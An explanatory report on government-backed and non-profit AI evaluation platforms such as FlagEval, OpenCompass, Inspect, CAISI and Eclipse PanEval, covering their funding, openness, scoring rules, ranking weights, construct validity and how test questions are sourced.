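# Government-backed open evaluation platforms for large AI models: who builds the tests, how adaptive testing works and what the results show

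## What these platforms are and who runs them

An AI evaluation platform tests AI models under common rules and publishes the results. It usually tests general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, rather than systems built for a single job like reading X-rays. The companies that make these models also publish test scores, but each company picks its own tests, runs them itself and decides which results to publish. Governments have reasons to want results from someone other than the developers, because they buy and regulate AI systems, subsidise some of the firms that build them, and worry about what hostile users could do with them.

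Since 2023, several governments have built platforms for evaluating large AI models or paid others to build them. The two best-known in China are FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a testing toolkit called Inspect and released it for free. In the US, models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). South Korea's government uses tests to choose winners in a contest for national models. These projects are quite different, though most of their operators call them "open".

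### From one question to a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, used to compare models, with a rule for deciding which replies count as correct. One item might consist of a photograph of a shop receipt, a question asking for the total, and the correct answer, 48.50, which the tester wrote down beforehand. A benchmark might have several hundred such items.

BAAI's staff have built a benchmark much like this for reading text in images. *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on FlagEval's software for models that handle images as well as text, describes the benchmark's scoring rule, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the stored answer. If the stored answer for a receipt's total is "48.50", the reply "The total is 48.50" passes but "The total is 48.5" fails, even though the amounts are equal. A reply that copies out every number on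 the receipt also passes. Scores therefore depend on small decisions about marking as well as on the questions.

A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. In the leaderboard from He and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 78.22 for recognising and understanding text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 77.63. On a 500-item test, that gap would be about three items. The table orders models by their average rank across the tests, which makes the gap look wider, with Gemini at 2.1 and Qwen at 4.6. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average rank of 4.2 on the English tests and 13.5 on the Chinese ones, which put it fourth overall.

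An evaluation platform is the system used to run benchmarks. It includes the software that sends items to models and collects replies, the computers, the people or programs that mark the answers, and usually a website with leaderboards. A platform needs staff and a budget, while a benchmark can be a file that anyone downloads. Britain's AI Security Institute lists in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* what it had to set up beyond the tests themselves, including somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to the companies that host models, and the computing power to host models itself. It adds that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely document it.

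### Three things "open" can mean

A platform can have open code, open questions or open entry, and having one of them implies little about the other two.

Open code means that anyone may read, copy and change the software that runs the tests. BAAI releases most of its toolkit under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial reuse, and some components under other terms, according to its public description of *FlagEval*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses Apache 2.0 for OpenCompass. The UK released Inspect under an open-source licence in May 2024. CAISI publishes findings and guidance but has no platform of its own for outsiders to install.

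The licence on the main FlagEval repository covers very little code. In mid-2025 the repository held less than seven kilobytes, according to *FlagEval evaluation platform* (2025), an entry in the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue. BAAI's own text there calls it a "meta-repository", meaning an index to separate projects, each with its own terms. Anyone who wants to rerun a FlagEval result has to find out which of those projects produced it.

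Open questions are public, so outsiders can inspect them for mistakes and check the marking. But developers can also train on them, by accident or on purpose, and a model that has seen the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Testers call the presence of test items or their answers in training data contamination, and it is one reason He and colleagues give for mixing their sources. Their leaderboard for models that answer questions about images uses nine public academic datasets and two that BAAI built. For models that generate images from text, BAAI wrote 414 prompts.

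Inspect has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, mostly versions of existing public benchmarks. The AI Security Institute does not publish the items for its most sensitive tests, such as those on weapons, because the items could help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore download the institute's tools but cannot repeat the work it cares about most.

Licences also restrict the use of some public test data. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the FlagEval index includes two collections of recorded Mandarin speech, one from people aged 75 to 85 and one from children aged three to five. Both carry a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use. A university can test a speech model on them freely, but a company would need legal advice before testing a product on them.

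Open entry means that any developer may submit a model. BAAI's *Chinese Open LLM Leaderboard* automatically evaluates the Chinese-language performance of models that users submit. The Shanghai AI Laboratory invites developers to send either a link to their model or a working connection to it. BAAI also asks outsiders to contribute tasks and datasets, and its FlagEval-Arena lets the public judge models by comparing the output of two systems side by side. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) say in *FlagEval-Arena* that they aimed the site at Chinese users outside the technical community and that its results differ from those of LM Arena, a better-known American site of the same type.

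Whoever installs Inspect can test any model without joining a queue and can keep the results private. CAISI and the AI Security Institute choose which models they test. They need a company's cooperation to test a model that is not yet on the market, but they can test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without permission.

### FlagEval and the question of who pays for it

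BAAI describes itself as a "private non-profit organization", which is accurate as to its legal form, but government bodies set it up. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District, Beijing's university quarter, launched it in November 2018. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, credits the national Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government. BAAI says its founding members include leading AI companies, universities and research institutes.

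BAAI started FlagEval in 2023. By April 2025 it reported having tested more than 800 models from around the world on more than 40 dimensions of ability. It publishes leaderboards, occasional overview reports (in July and December 2024) and research papers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on questions that a program can mark.

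BAAI does not name a public programme as the platform's funder in its descriptions, and Qin and colleagues do not name one in their acknowledgements. The best primary evidence of public funding covers only one component, FlagEvalMM. He and colleagues thank the National Science and Technology Major Project of China for supporting it, under a grant whose number begins with 2022. In August 2022, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published a call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, with a planned 472 million yuan of central government money for AI research across 16 tasks. The grant probably came from this call, although He and colleagues do not mention it.

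The call also suggests why a ministry would want a platform like this. One of its tasks funded teams to build foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Each project ran for one year, after which the ministry would extend the better ones. To be considered, a team had to enter its model in public tests on a platform that the programme would designate, and the ministry would weigh the results heavily in the final review and in deciding on further funding. The call did not name the platform. FlagEval is a natural candidate because Cheng (2023), in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*, reported that FlagOpen, the BAAI software collection that includes its evaluation tools, had been part of a ministry project on open-source platforms since 2021. Public research money clearly reaches FlagEval's team, but it is still a guess that one national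 programme pays for the whole platform or that the ministry made it the official test site.

BAAI also competes in the field it judges. It has released families of language models under the names Aquila, OpenSeek and WuDao, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counted 149 BAAI models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. By the time of its 2026 conference, BAAI put the total at more than 200 in a press release carried by Barchart (2026). BAAI's president, Zhongyuan Wang, is a contributor to the *FlagEval Findings Report*, so the separation between BAAI's model builders and its testers does not extend to its leadership.

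It is hard to tell from BAAI's published results whether this has biased any of them. He et al. report scores for twelve models that answer questions about images and nine that generate images. None of the 21 is BAAI's own, so the tables cannot show how the platform treats its operator's models.

### OpenCompass, Inspect and CAISI

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with backing from the Shanghai city government, and it released OpenCompass in 2023. OpenCompass combines an open-source testing toolkit, whose modular design became a model for other test software, with public leaderboards and a site where researchers can share benchmarks. Like BAAI, the laboratory both tests models and trains its own, which include the InternLM language models and the InternVL family, which handles images. In the FlagEval table, InternVL2.5-78B ties with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an average rank of 6.9. In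 this case one state-backed laboratory tested another's model, which is a better check than either laboratory testing its own.

Inspect belongs outright to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, through its taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute. The UK set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented Inspect's public release as the first time a state-backed body had led the development of an AI safety testing platform and released it for wider use. The claim depends largely on the word "safety", since BAAI had published general evaluation tools a year earlier.

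Inspect is a software library for defining a task, running a model through it in one or many steps, scoring the outcome and keeping a full log. The institute counted more than 240 contributors to the main package by June 2026. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, built its cloud testing system on top of Inspect. The institute says other governments also use it but does not name them. The evidence for how widely Inspect is used comes largely from its maker, but Apollo and METR, which have their own reputations to protect, have publicly confirmed that they use it.

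The Engineering Playbook describes the institute's set-up beyond the library in five layers: writing tests, isolating them so that a model cannot do damage, connecting to the companies that host models, running the work, and scaling up to supercomputers for the largest open-weight models. The stated aim is to let other organisations build an equivalent institute without starting from scratch. The institute publishes reports on models it chooses to examine. It does not offer a general leaderboard or train general-purpose models for release.

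Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and it stayed within NIST. CAISI publishes evaluations of particular models and guidance for people who run tests. Chinese models feature prominently in its public evaluations, which cover several models from DeepSeek, including the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In one guidance document, CAISI argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their figures.

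NIST has announced several agreements between CAISI and other organisations, including OpenMined, a non-profit, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. The agreement with the General Services Administration involves CAISI in evaluating AI products when the government is choosing them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also told CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers. NIST's announcements give no budget figure for the centre. CAISI has no models of its own to promote, but it belongs to a government that openly wants American companies to win, which is relevant to its choice to evaluate DeepSeek.

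The British and American bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member, so FlagEval and OpenCompass are not represented in the main forum where state testers agree on methods. This makes BAAI's arrangement with a European foundation more interesting.

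### Non-profit test builders

Outsiders wrote most of the tests that state testers use. Many come from academics, and some from non-profit organisations set up for the purpose.

The US-based ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles on coloured grids in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, a software engineer, published the first set in 2019, and he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving it in 2024. The foundation publishes practice puzzles and keeps others private for official scoring. The private puzzles form a held-out benchmark, which developers cannot train on because its items are not public.

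MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or abusive requests in twelve categories of hazard. Christoph suggests regulators could use it as part of a common international standard. MLCommons takes money from technology companies whose products it measures. It responds to this conflict of interest with shared governance, and it does not train competing models.

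The AI Verify Foundation has the closest government ties of these. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, created it in 2023 as a non-profit that companies can join as members. It offers open-source testing toolkits, including one for applications built on language models. BAAI's proposal for a European version of FlagEval names the foundation as a partner in future work.

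### How FlagEval became a European project

The Eclipse Foundation is a non-profit association under Belgian law that hosts open-source software projects. It had 305 members at the end of March 2026, according to its *A message from the Executive Director* (2026), and its 15 strategic members included the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the European Space Agency, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. It mainly provides projects with governance by holding their trademarks, keeping the contribution process public and preventing any single company from owning the result.

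On 24 March 2026 Qigang Zhu posted a proposal on the foundation's website for a project called Eclipse PanEval, arguing that European law would soon create a demand that no existing tool could meet (Zhu, 2026). The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, adds security requirements for digital products. According to Zhu, no open-source framework combined alignment with the EU's conformity assessments, coverage of both safety and cybersecurity, and neutral governance.

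COMPL-AI narrows that gap. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released this open set of 27 benchmarks in 2024 and mapped it to the requirements of the AI Act. The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations* reported that many leading models scored only about 50% on its cybersecurity and fairness tests. By Zhu's criteria, COMPL-AI lacked the backing of a neutral foundation.

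Three days after the proposal, on 27 March, BAAI and the Eclipse Foundation signed a cooperation agreement at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology event in Beijing. Associated Press of Pakistan's *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe* quoted Michael Plagge, a vice-president of the foundation, as saying that more would follow with Chinese partners, possibly in the car industry as well as in AI. On 13 April the foundation's management office asked the committee for technology projects to oversee PanEval, and Beaton (2026), in *New project proposal Eclipse PanEval*, voted in favour. PanEval passed its creation review, the formal step that turns a proposal into a project, on 6 May. It then entered the incubation phase, where new Eclipse projects start.

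The two partners describe the software differently. Under Zhu's plan, BAAI would contribute the FlagEval code, the FlagEvalMM framework and a collection of benchmark datasets, and would move the existing codebase to an Eclipse Foundation repository within a month of approval. In its announcement, *Eclipse PanEval*, the foundation says that PanEval builds on FlagEval's concepts and architecture but has an independent codebase and its own line of development. It calls this a "de-risking" strategy, so that European developers can adapt the software without having to follow every change made in Beijing.

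The accounts are compatible if PanEval starts as a copy of FlagEval and then develops separately, which is common in open-source software. How independent it becomes will depend on who writes the code after the first month. One sign that the project still had some way to go is that its official scope on the foundation's project page, *Eclipse PanEval*, includes an open leaderboard but gives the address of BAAI's own FlagEval site.

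Alignment with the AI Act is a later goal of the project. Zhu sets out three releases, none with a hard deadline. Version 1.0, in months three to six, would provide a complete process for testing language models, with a leaderboard. Version 2.0, in months seven to nine, would add side-by-side comparison by users and tests for robots and for models that handle images. Work on connecting the tests to tools for complying with EU rules would begin only with version 3.0, in months ten to fifteen. Counting from the May review, that work would start in early 2027 at the earliest. By Christoph's account, the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. Companies with urgent obligations would therefore have to prepare their first evidence some other way. Shortly after the review, the Eclipse Foundation's statistics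 page showed no activity in the project's repositories, and the project page listed no releases.

The scope also excludes training models, running them in production and certifying legal compliance, and it describes what PanEval supplies as "evaluation tooling, not legal advice". A good PanEval score would therefore have no legal force. The AI Act puts the duty on the company that provides the model. For the models with the most serious risks, that company must test, document the results and report serious incidents. A shared tool could make testing cheaper and the results easier to compare, but regulators would still decide whether the testing was enough. The foundation's announcement's wording is looser, and a hurried reader could take its phrase "support compliance" to mean more than the scope allows.

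Zhu notes that some of the datasets carry the same non-commercial licence as the Mandarin speech recordings, yet the project is meant to serve companies entering the European market. The proposal describes the third-party components as free of licence conflicts with Apache 2.0. That may well be true of the software, but a company could still be unable to use some of the questions.

The EU's own institutions have started on a separate AI testing platform. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, reports that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are to build it together. Both were already experimenting with Chinese open-weight models, and the research centre ran them on its own protected computers alongside American and European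 ones. The article does not mention PanEval. An official European platform could become PanEval's most important user, or it could make PanEval unnecessary.

BAAI has also kept building platforms in Beijing. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a separate platform for safety testing, with several Chinese universities and institutes, as Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) reported. The table shows each operator's position.

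| Platform and operator | Funder | What is open | Does the operator train models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlagEval, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing city and science ministry back the academy; a national research grant supported FlagEvalMM; no confirmed programme for the whole platform | Most code; many of the questions; entry to at least one leaderboard | Yes: Aquila, OpenSeek, WuDao and others |
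| OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government backs the laboratory | Code; many of the questions; entry on request | Yes: InternLM, InternVL |
| Inspect, UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Code and more than 200 ready-made tests; sensitive questions stay private; anyone can run it, with no central entry | No general-purpose models for release |
| CAISI, within NIST | US government; no published budget figure in NIST's announcements | Selected results and guidance; CAISI chooses the models | No |
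| PanEval, Eclipse Foundation | BAAI contributes the code; the foundation hosts the project | Code under Apache 2.0; some datasets bar commercial use; leaderboard planned | No, though BAAI and some foundation members do |
| ARC-AGI, ARC Prize Foundation | Donors | Practice puzzles; official test puzzles stay private | No |
| AILuminate, MLCommons | Member organisations | Method and practice questions; official test questions stay private | No, though some members do |
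| AI Verify toolkits, AI Verify Foundation | Singapore's government and member companies | Code | No, though some members do |

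## Deciding what to measure

Even with working software, an operator must choose which abilities to test and how to score a model's replies. These choices come before anyone writes a question, and they can decide which model ranks first.

### Capability, task and metric

FlagEval divides a test into a capability, a task and a metric. The capability is the ability the operator wants to measure, such as reasoning or mathematical skill. The task is the form of the test, and the metric is the rule for scoring the replies. Zhu describes these parts in PanEval, the European project that builds on FlagEval, as what to evaluate, how to evaluate it and how to measure the result. According to the index that Ecosyste.ms copied, FlagEval has five tasks and four categories of metric.

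A capability such as factual accuracy can be tested with different tasks. One is open questions, such as "Which river flows through Vienna?", which a model must answer in its own words. Another is multiple choice, which gives higher scores for the same knowledge. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options will average 62.5%.

Suppose the operator writes 200 open questions and uses two metrics. Correctness is the share of questions the model gets right. Robustness to rewording is the share it gets right in all three of the wordings the operator tries (one might be "Vienna lies on which river?"). Model A gets 160 questions right in the original wording but only 120 in all three. Model B gets 152 and 140. A leads on correctness by 80% to 76%, and B leads on robustness by 70% to 60%. A company building a helpline, where callers phrase the same question in many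 ways, would have reason to prefer B.

Academic researchers use nearly the same scheme. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", its term for the capability. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

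The number of dimensions a platform reports depends a good deal on how its staff label them. PanEval lists factuality as a task, alongside coding and depth estimation, although factuality is a capability by its own definitions. It advertises more than 40 tasks, whereas FlagEval has more than 40 capabilities and five tasks.

### China's national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), numbered GB/T 45288.2-2025, was published and took effect on 28 February 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so no company has to follow it, although a ministry or state-owned buyer could require it in a contract. According to its introduction, the standard was needed because users could not easily judge between the more than one hundred large-model products and leaderboards that already existed.

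More than 70 organisations drafted the standard under the national committee for information technology standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first, and the list also includes BAAI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. Two of the individual drafters, Kai Chen and Songyang Zhang, share their names with people credited on *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The teams behind both Chinese platforms therefore probably helped write the standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Tencent and Zhipu, which sell the kind of models the standard covers, also took part.

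The standard sorts abilities into understanding and generation. Ten of the 30 understanding tasks involve only text, such as extracting information, mathematical and causal reasoning, explaining code and reading long documents. The others use images, video and sound, and range from answering questions about a chart to spotting traffic accidents in footage. The 16 generation tasks include summarising, translating, writing code and producing pictures or speech from text. One task tests whether a model can break a job into steps, but none requires it to use tools and finish the job.

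Most tasks are divided into narrower abilities. Mathematical reasoning, for example, covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday word problems and statistics. Each ability needs at least 200 test items, so mathematics would need at least 1,000. Testers run everything three times and average the results. A text model must pass 12 basic tasks before it moves on to five "enhanced" ones, which include mathematics and code. The standard sets no pass mark.

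Testers may use programs, people or other models to do the grading:

- For automatic grading, they must prepare reference answers and define the scoring rules in the test script.
- Human graders need written criteria and training, and the operator must check their scores for bias and inconsistency.
- For a model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, the operator must choose one suited to the task, write the criteria into its instructions and have people review its work. It may use several judges to check one another.

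The scoring rules fit some tasks badly. Most understanding tasks get an accuracy score or something close to it. For generation, the standard's only measures are human ratings and BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference translation. Yet the standard describes code generation in terms of whether the code runs and gives the right output, which a program can check more cheaply and reliably than a person.

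An annex sets out the human ratings. Graders score each reply from one to five overall, and separately for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, compliance with instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. To get full marks for consistency, a model must keep its reasoning the same when a question is reworded, which is similar to the robustness metric above. Harmful content includes bias, violence and anything that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". The annex calls for weighted averages but does not give the weights.

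The rules for datasets are general. Operators must collect data lawfully, protect privacy, cover every indicator, represent varied settings and use common file formats. They must also combine open-source data with their own and update the collection regularly. The rules do not require operators to keep questions secret.

### How the schemes differ in coverage

OpenCompass covers more than 100 datasets, which Cao and colleagues group into knowledge, reasoning, computation, science, language, code and long texts, with a few that fit none of these groups. They name "safety compliance" among the dimensions, but none of the datasets they describe tests safety. The platform handles only text so far, and they list images and multi-turn conversation as future work.

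*General Language Capability Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, covers three main areas: natural language proficiency, disciplinary expertise and safety. The language tests range from answering questions to role-play, and the expertise tests cover school and university subjects. The safety tests use both openly malicious requests and disguised ones.

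| Scheme | Main divisions | Types of material | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanEval | Capability, task and metric; more than 40 tasks | Text, images, speech | Cuts across every type of model |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | 30 understanding tasks and 16 generation tasks | Text, images, video, sound | One of eight human ratings, in an annex |
| OpenCompass | Seven domains and a miscellaneous group | Text | Named as a dimension, with no safety test among the datasets described |
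| HKU Business School | Language, academic subjects, safety | Text | One of three dimensions |

### Breadth, depth and second-hand questions

An operator that has room for 2,000 questions might test ten capabilities with 200 questions each, or two with 1,000 each. If a model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points with 200 questions and ±2.5 with 1,000. Running the same 200 questions three times, as the Chinese standard requires, evens out the model's variation from run to run, but not the error that comes from which 200 questions the operator chose. The standard's minimum therefore gives little basis for ranking models with similar scores.

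Operators often compromise by supporting many tests and publishing results for only a few. OpenCompass has over 100 datasets, but the ranking that Cao and colleagues print uses six. The full set mostly benefits users who run the software themselves.

Reusing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it lets an operator compare its results with those of others. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones, and 43.3% included new handwritten items. They prefer new data because reused data brings its flaws and risk of contamination with it. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers. AIME 2025 is one of the six tests in the OpenCompass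 ranking.

Hong Kong's testers combine items from established benchmarks with recent school-entrance papers, university assessments and questions sent in by users of language models, according to HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*. This takes more work than downloading a benchmark, but the familiar items allow comparison, and developers are less likely to have trained on the rest.

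### How weights reverse a ranking

Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each dimension counts. Here are scores out of 100 for two invented models.

| | Factual accuracy | Coding | Translation | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 75.0 | 78.75 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.0 | 75.25 |

With equal weights, B wins by two points. If factual accuracy counts for half, A wins by 3.5 points, although both models' answers are the same. A overtakes B when the weight on factual accuracy passes about 39%, with the rest split evenly. Equal weighting, which CAISI uses for the domains it tests, is also a choice.

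The same thing has happened in a published ranking. In *Unveiling the Competitive Dynamics*, an early report from the Hong Kong project, Jiang, Li and Liu (2024) asked nine experts to set the weights, which averaged 40.56% for language, 32.22% for academic subjects and 27.22% for safety. Meta's Llama 2 came third in English with 75.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 came fourth with 73.7. GPT-4 was ahead on language (84.0 to 80.1) and academic subjects (76.6 to 60.9), but scored 54.9 on safety against Llama 2's 85.1. Without safety, and with the other two weights in the same proportion, GPT-4 would have led by about nine points. The two would have tied if safety had been weighted at roughly 23%, so a slightly different panel of experts could have produced the opposite order.

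Choosing which tests to include is another, less obvious way to weight a ranking. The OpenCompass ranking is a plain average of six scores, in which Zhipu's GLM-5 has 78.98 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 78.84. GPT-5 is ahead on four of the six tests, and without the coding test, LiveCodeBench, it would lead by 77.96 to 77.54.

Tests with widely varying scores also affect the ranking by average more than tests with similar scores. Among the top ten models in that table, scores span about 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and about five on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Each test counts for a sixth of the average, but the exam accounts for much more of the difference between the models' averages.

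Duplicate tests have a similar effect. An operator that averages four mathematics benchmarks and one writing benchmark gives mathematics 80% of the weight, perhaps unintentionally. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that redundant benchmarks can give disproportionate weight to whatever they measure repeatedly.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

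Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. If a reasoning benchmark has low construct validity, a buyer may learn little about a model's reasoning from a high score.

Bean and colleagues, whose affiliations include Britain's AI Security Institute, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. When two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately,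 so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

A test can fail by leaving out part of an ability, as AIME does with awkward numbers, or by measuring something else as well. Because FlagEval rejects "48.5" when the stored answer is "48.50", it tests formatting as well as reading. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, or letting models retry, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a lack of the ability being tested.

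A benchmark's label can misstate what it measures. Cao and colleagues classify GPQA as a knowledge benchmark and describe it as a test of memorised facts in fields that include history and literature. But GPQA was introduced as a graduate-level, "Google-proof" benchmark, meaning that a web search should not give the answers away. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses how scores on five benchmarks vary together, and groups GPQA with competition mathematics rather than with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An operator who treats a GPQA score as a measure of general knowledge would credit models with the wrong strength.

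The World Internet Conference's *Cognitive Alignment · Scenario Deepening · Ecological Collaboration* (2026), a report by China Telecom researchers, describes a growing gap between high benchmark scores and weak performance in practice, which it attributes partly to contamination. It recommends evaluating security, compliance, efficiency and fairness as well as capability.

### Whether more dimensions tell more

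Adding dimensions to an evaluation gives a fuller picture only if they rank models differently, and many do not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The correlation was almost as high between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests in the same category (0.79).

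Principal component analysis gives a way to measure this overlap across a whole set of tests. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. When the scores are standardised, each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so the share explained by this first component is

λ₁ / K,

where K is the number of benchmarks and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, λ₁ is 4.50, so one number accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models. The equivalent figure for batteries of human cognitive tests is usually 40–60%.

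In larger collections, a single factor explains a smaller but still high share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in a set of frontier models, and no other component was larger than random data would produce. Sub-scores within a single benchmark can also overlap. *BenchScope* (2026) cites a study in which IFEval's 25 types of instruction reduced to far fewer underlying abilities.

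These results undermine the claim that a 40-dimension profile gives 40 separate facts about a model, but they do not prove that models have one general ability. Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. Model size also contributes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. His statistical model, which accounted for size separately, no longer had that dominant factor and fitted the scores better.

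Developers' priorities could also produce the pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives every score, with a "contingent" one, in which abilities are separate but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained only about half the variance. A weaker second component was higher for models that were good at working with software but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

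Buyers need to see these smaller differences on a platform that compares current rivals. A rank correlation of 0.73 means that one ranking accounts for only about half the variation in another (0.73² is 0.53), although some of the rest is noise. Krakauer also found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived. That result is based on eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, so it is only weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

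The Hong Kong scores show which dimensions add information. Across the 16 models in the English ranking, language and academic subjects have a correlation of 0.91, so either one would give most of the information in both. Safety adds more, because it correlates with language at 0.64 and with academic subjects at only 0.47. This difference is also why the weight on safety could put Llama 2 above GPT-4, since weights have little effect when dimensions agree.

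An operator can check for overlap before paying for another test. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* tried to predict each of 12 benchmarks from the other 11, estimating each model's score from data on the other models. Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others, and one, BLINK, ranked models differently from all the rest. A predictable benchmark can still be useful as a cheap substitute for several similar ones. But an operator that runs all the similar benchmarks would often learn more by dropping a few and spending the money on extra questions about abilities that the remaining tests cannot predict.

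## Writing the questions and keeping them from being gamed

An operator can collect questions from examinations and contests, ask people to write them, have a model generate them, or adapt an existing benchmark. Most item banks, the stocks of questions that operators draw tests from, combine several of these sources. The mix affects the test's cost, the number of faulty questions, and the chance that the answers are in developers' training data.

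### Where the questions come from

Exam papers are a cheap source of questions and usually come with official answers. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai used them for LLMEval-3, a test of academic knowledge in Chinese that the group now calls LLMEval-Fair. According to *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), more than 30 graduate students checked questions in their own subjects. Two students reviewed each question, and the group kept 78,009 after removing those with factual errors or irrelevant answers.

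Writing questions by hand takes far more labour. According to *LLMEval* (2023), 20 college students contributed 15 to 25 questions each to the group's first round of testing, for a total of 453. At that rate, filling a bank the size of LLMEval-3's would take almost 10,000 students.

Models can generate more questions from ones that people have already checked. Zhang and colleagues used a model to turn each multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank questions, one for each option, and to split questions about long passages into true-or-false statements. This brought the bank to more than 220,000 questions. In a controlled comparison, models ranked in the same order on the expanded questions as on the originals, with no significant difference in scores. However, a model can get about half of true-or-false statements right by guessing. When BAAI's FlagEval team tested reasoning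 models, Qin and colleagues merged groups of yes-or-no questions into single items so that a guess would rarely succeed.

The FlagEval team also adapted public benchmarks. It had a model write prompts in the style of 20 from IFEval, a test of instruction-following, then reviewed and edited them and kept 57. For a code-breaking test, it used ciphers much like those in CipherBench, a public benchmark, but changed the hidden messages. It also told models that a friend had sent them a hidden message, whereas CipherBench gives them the coded text with no explanation. Scores were higher than CipherBench's official results, so some of CipherBench's difficulty came from having to guess what the question was.

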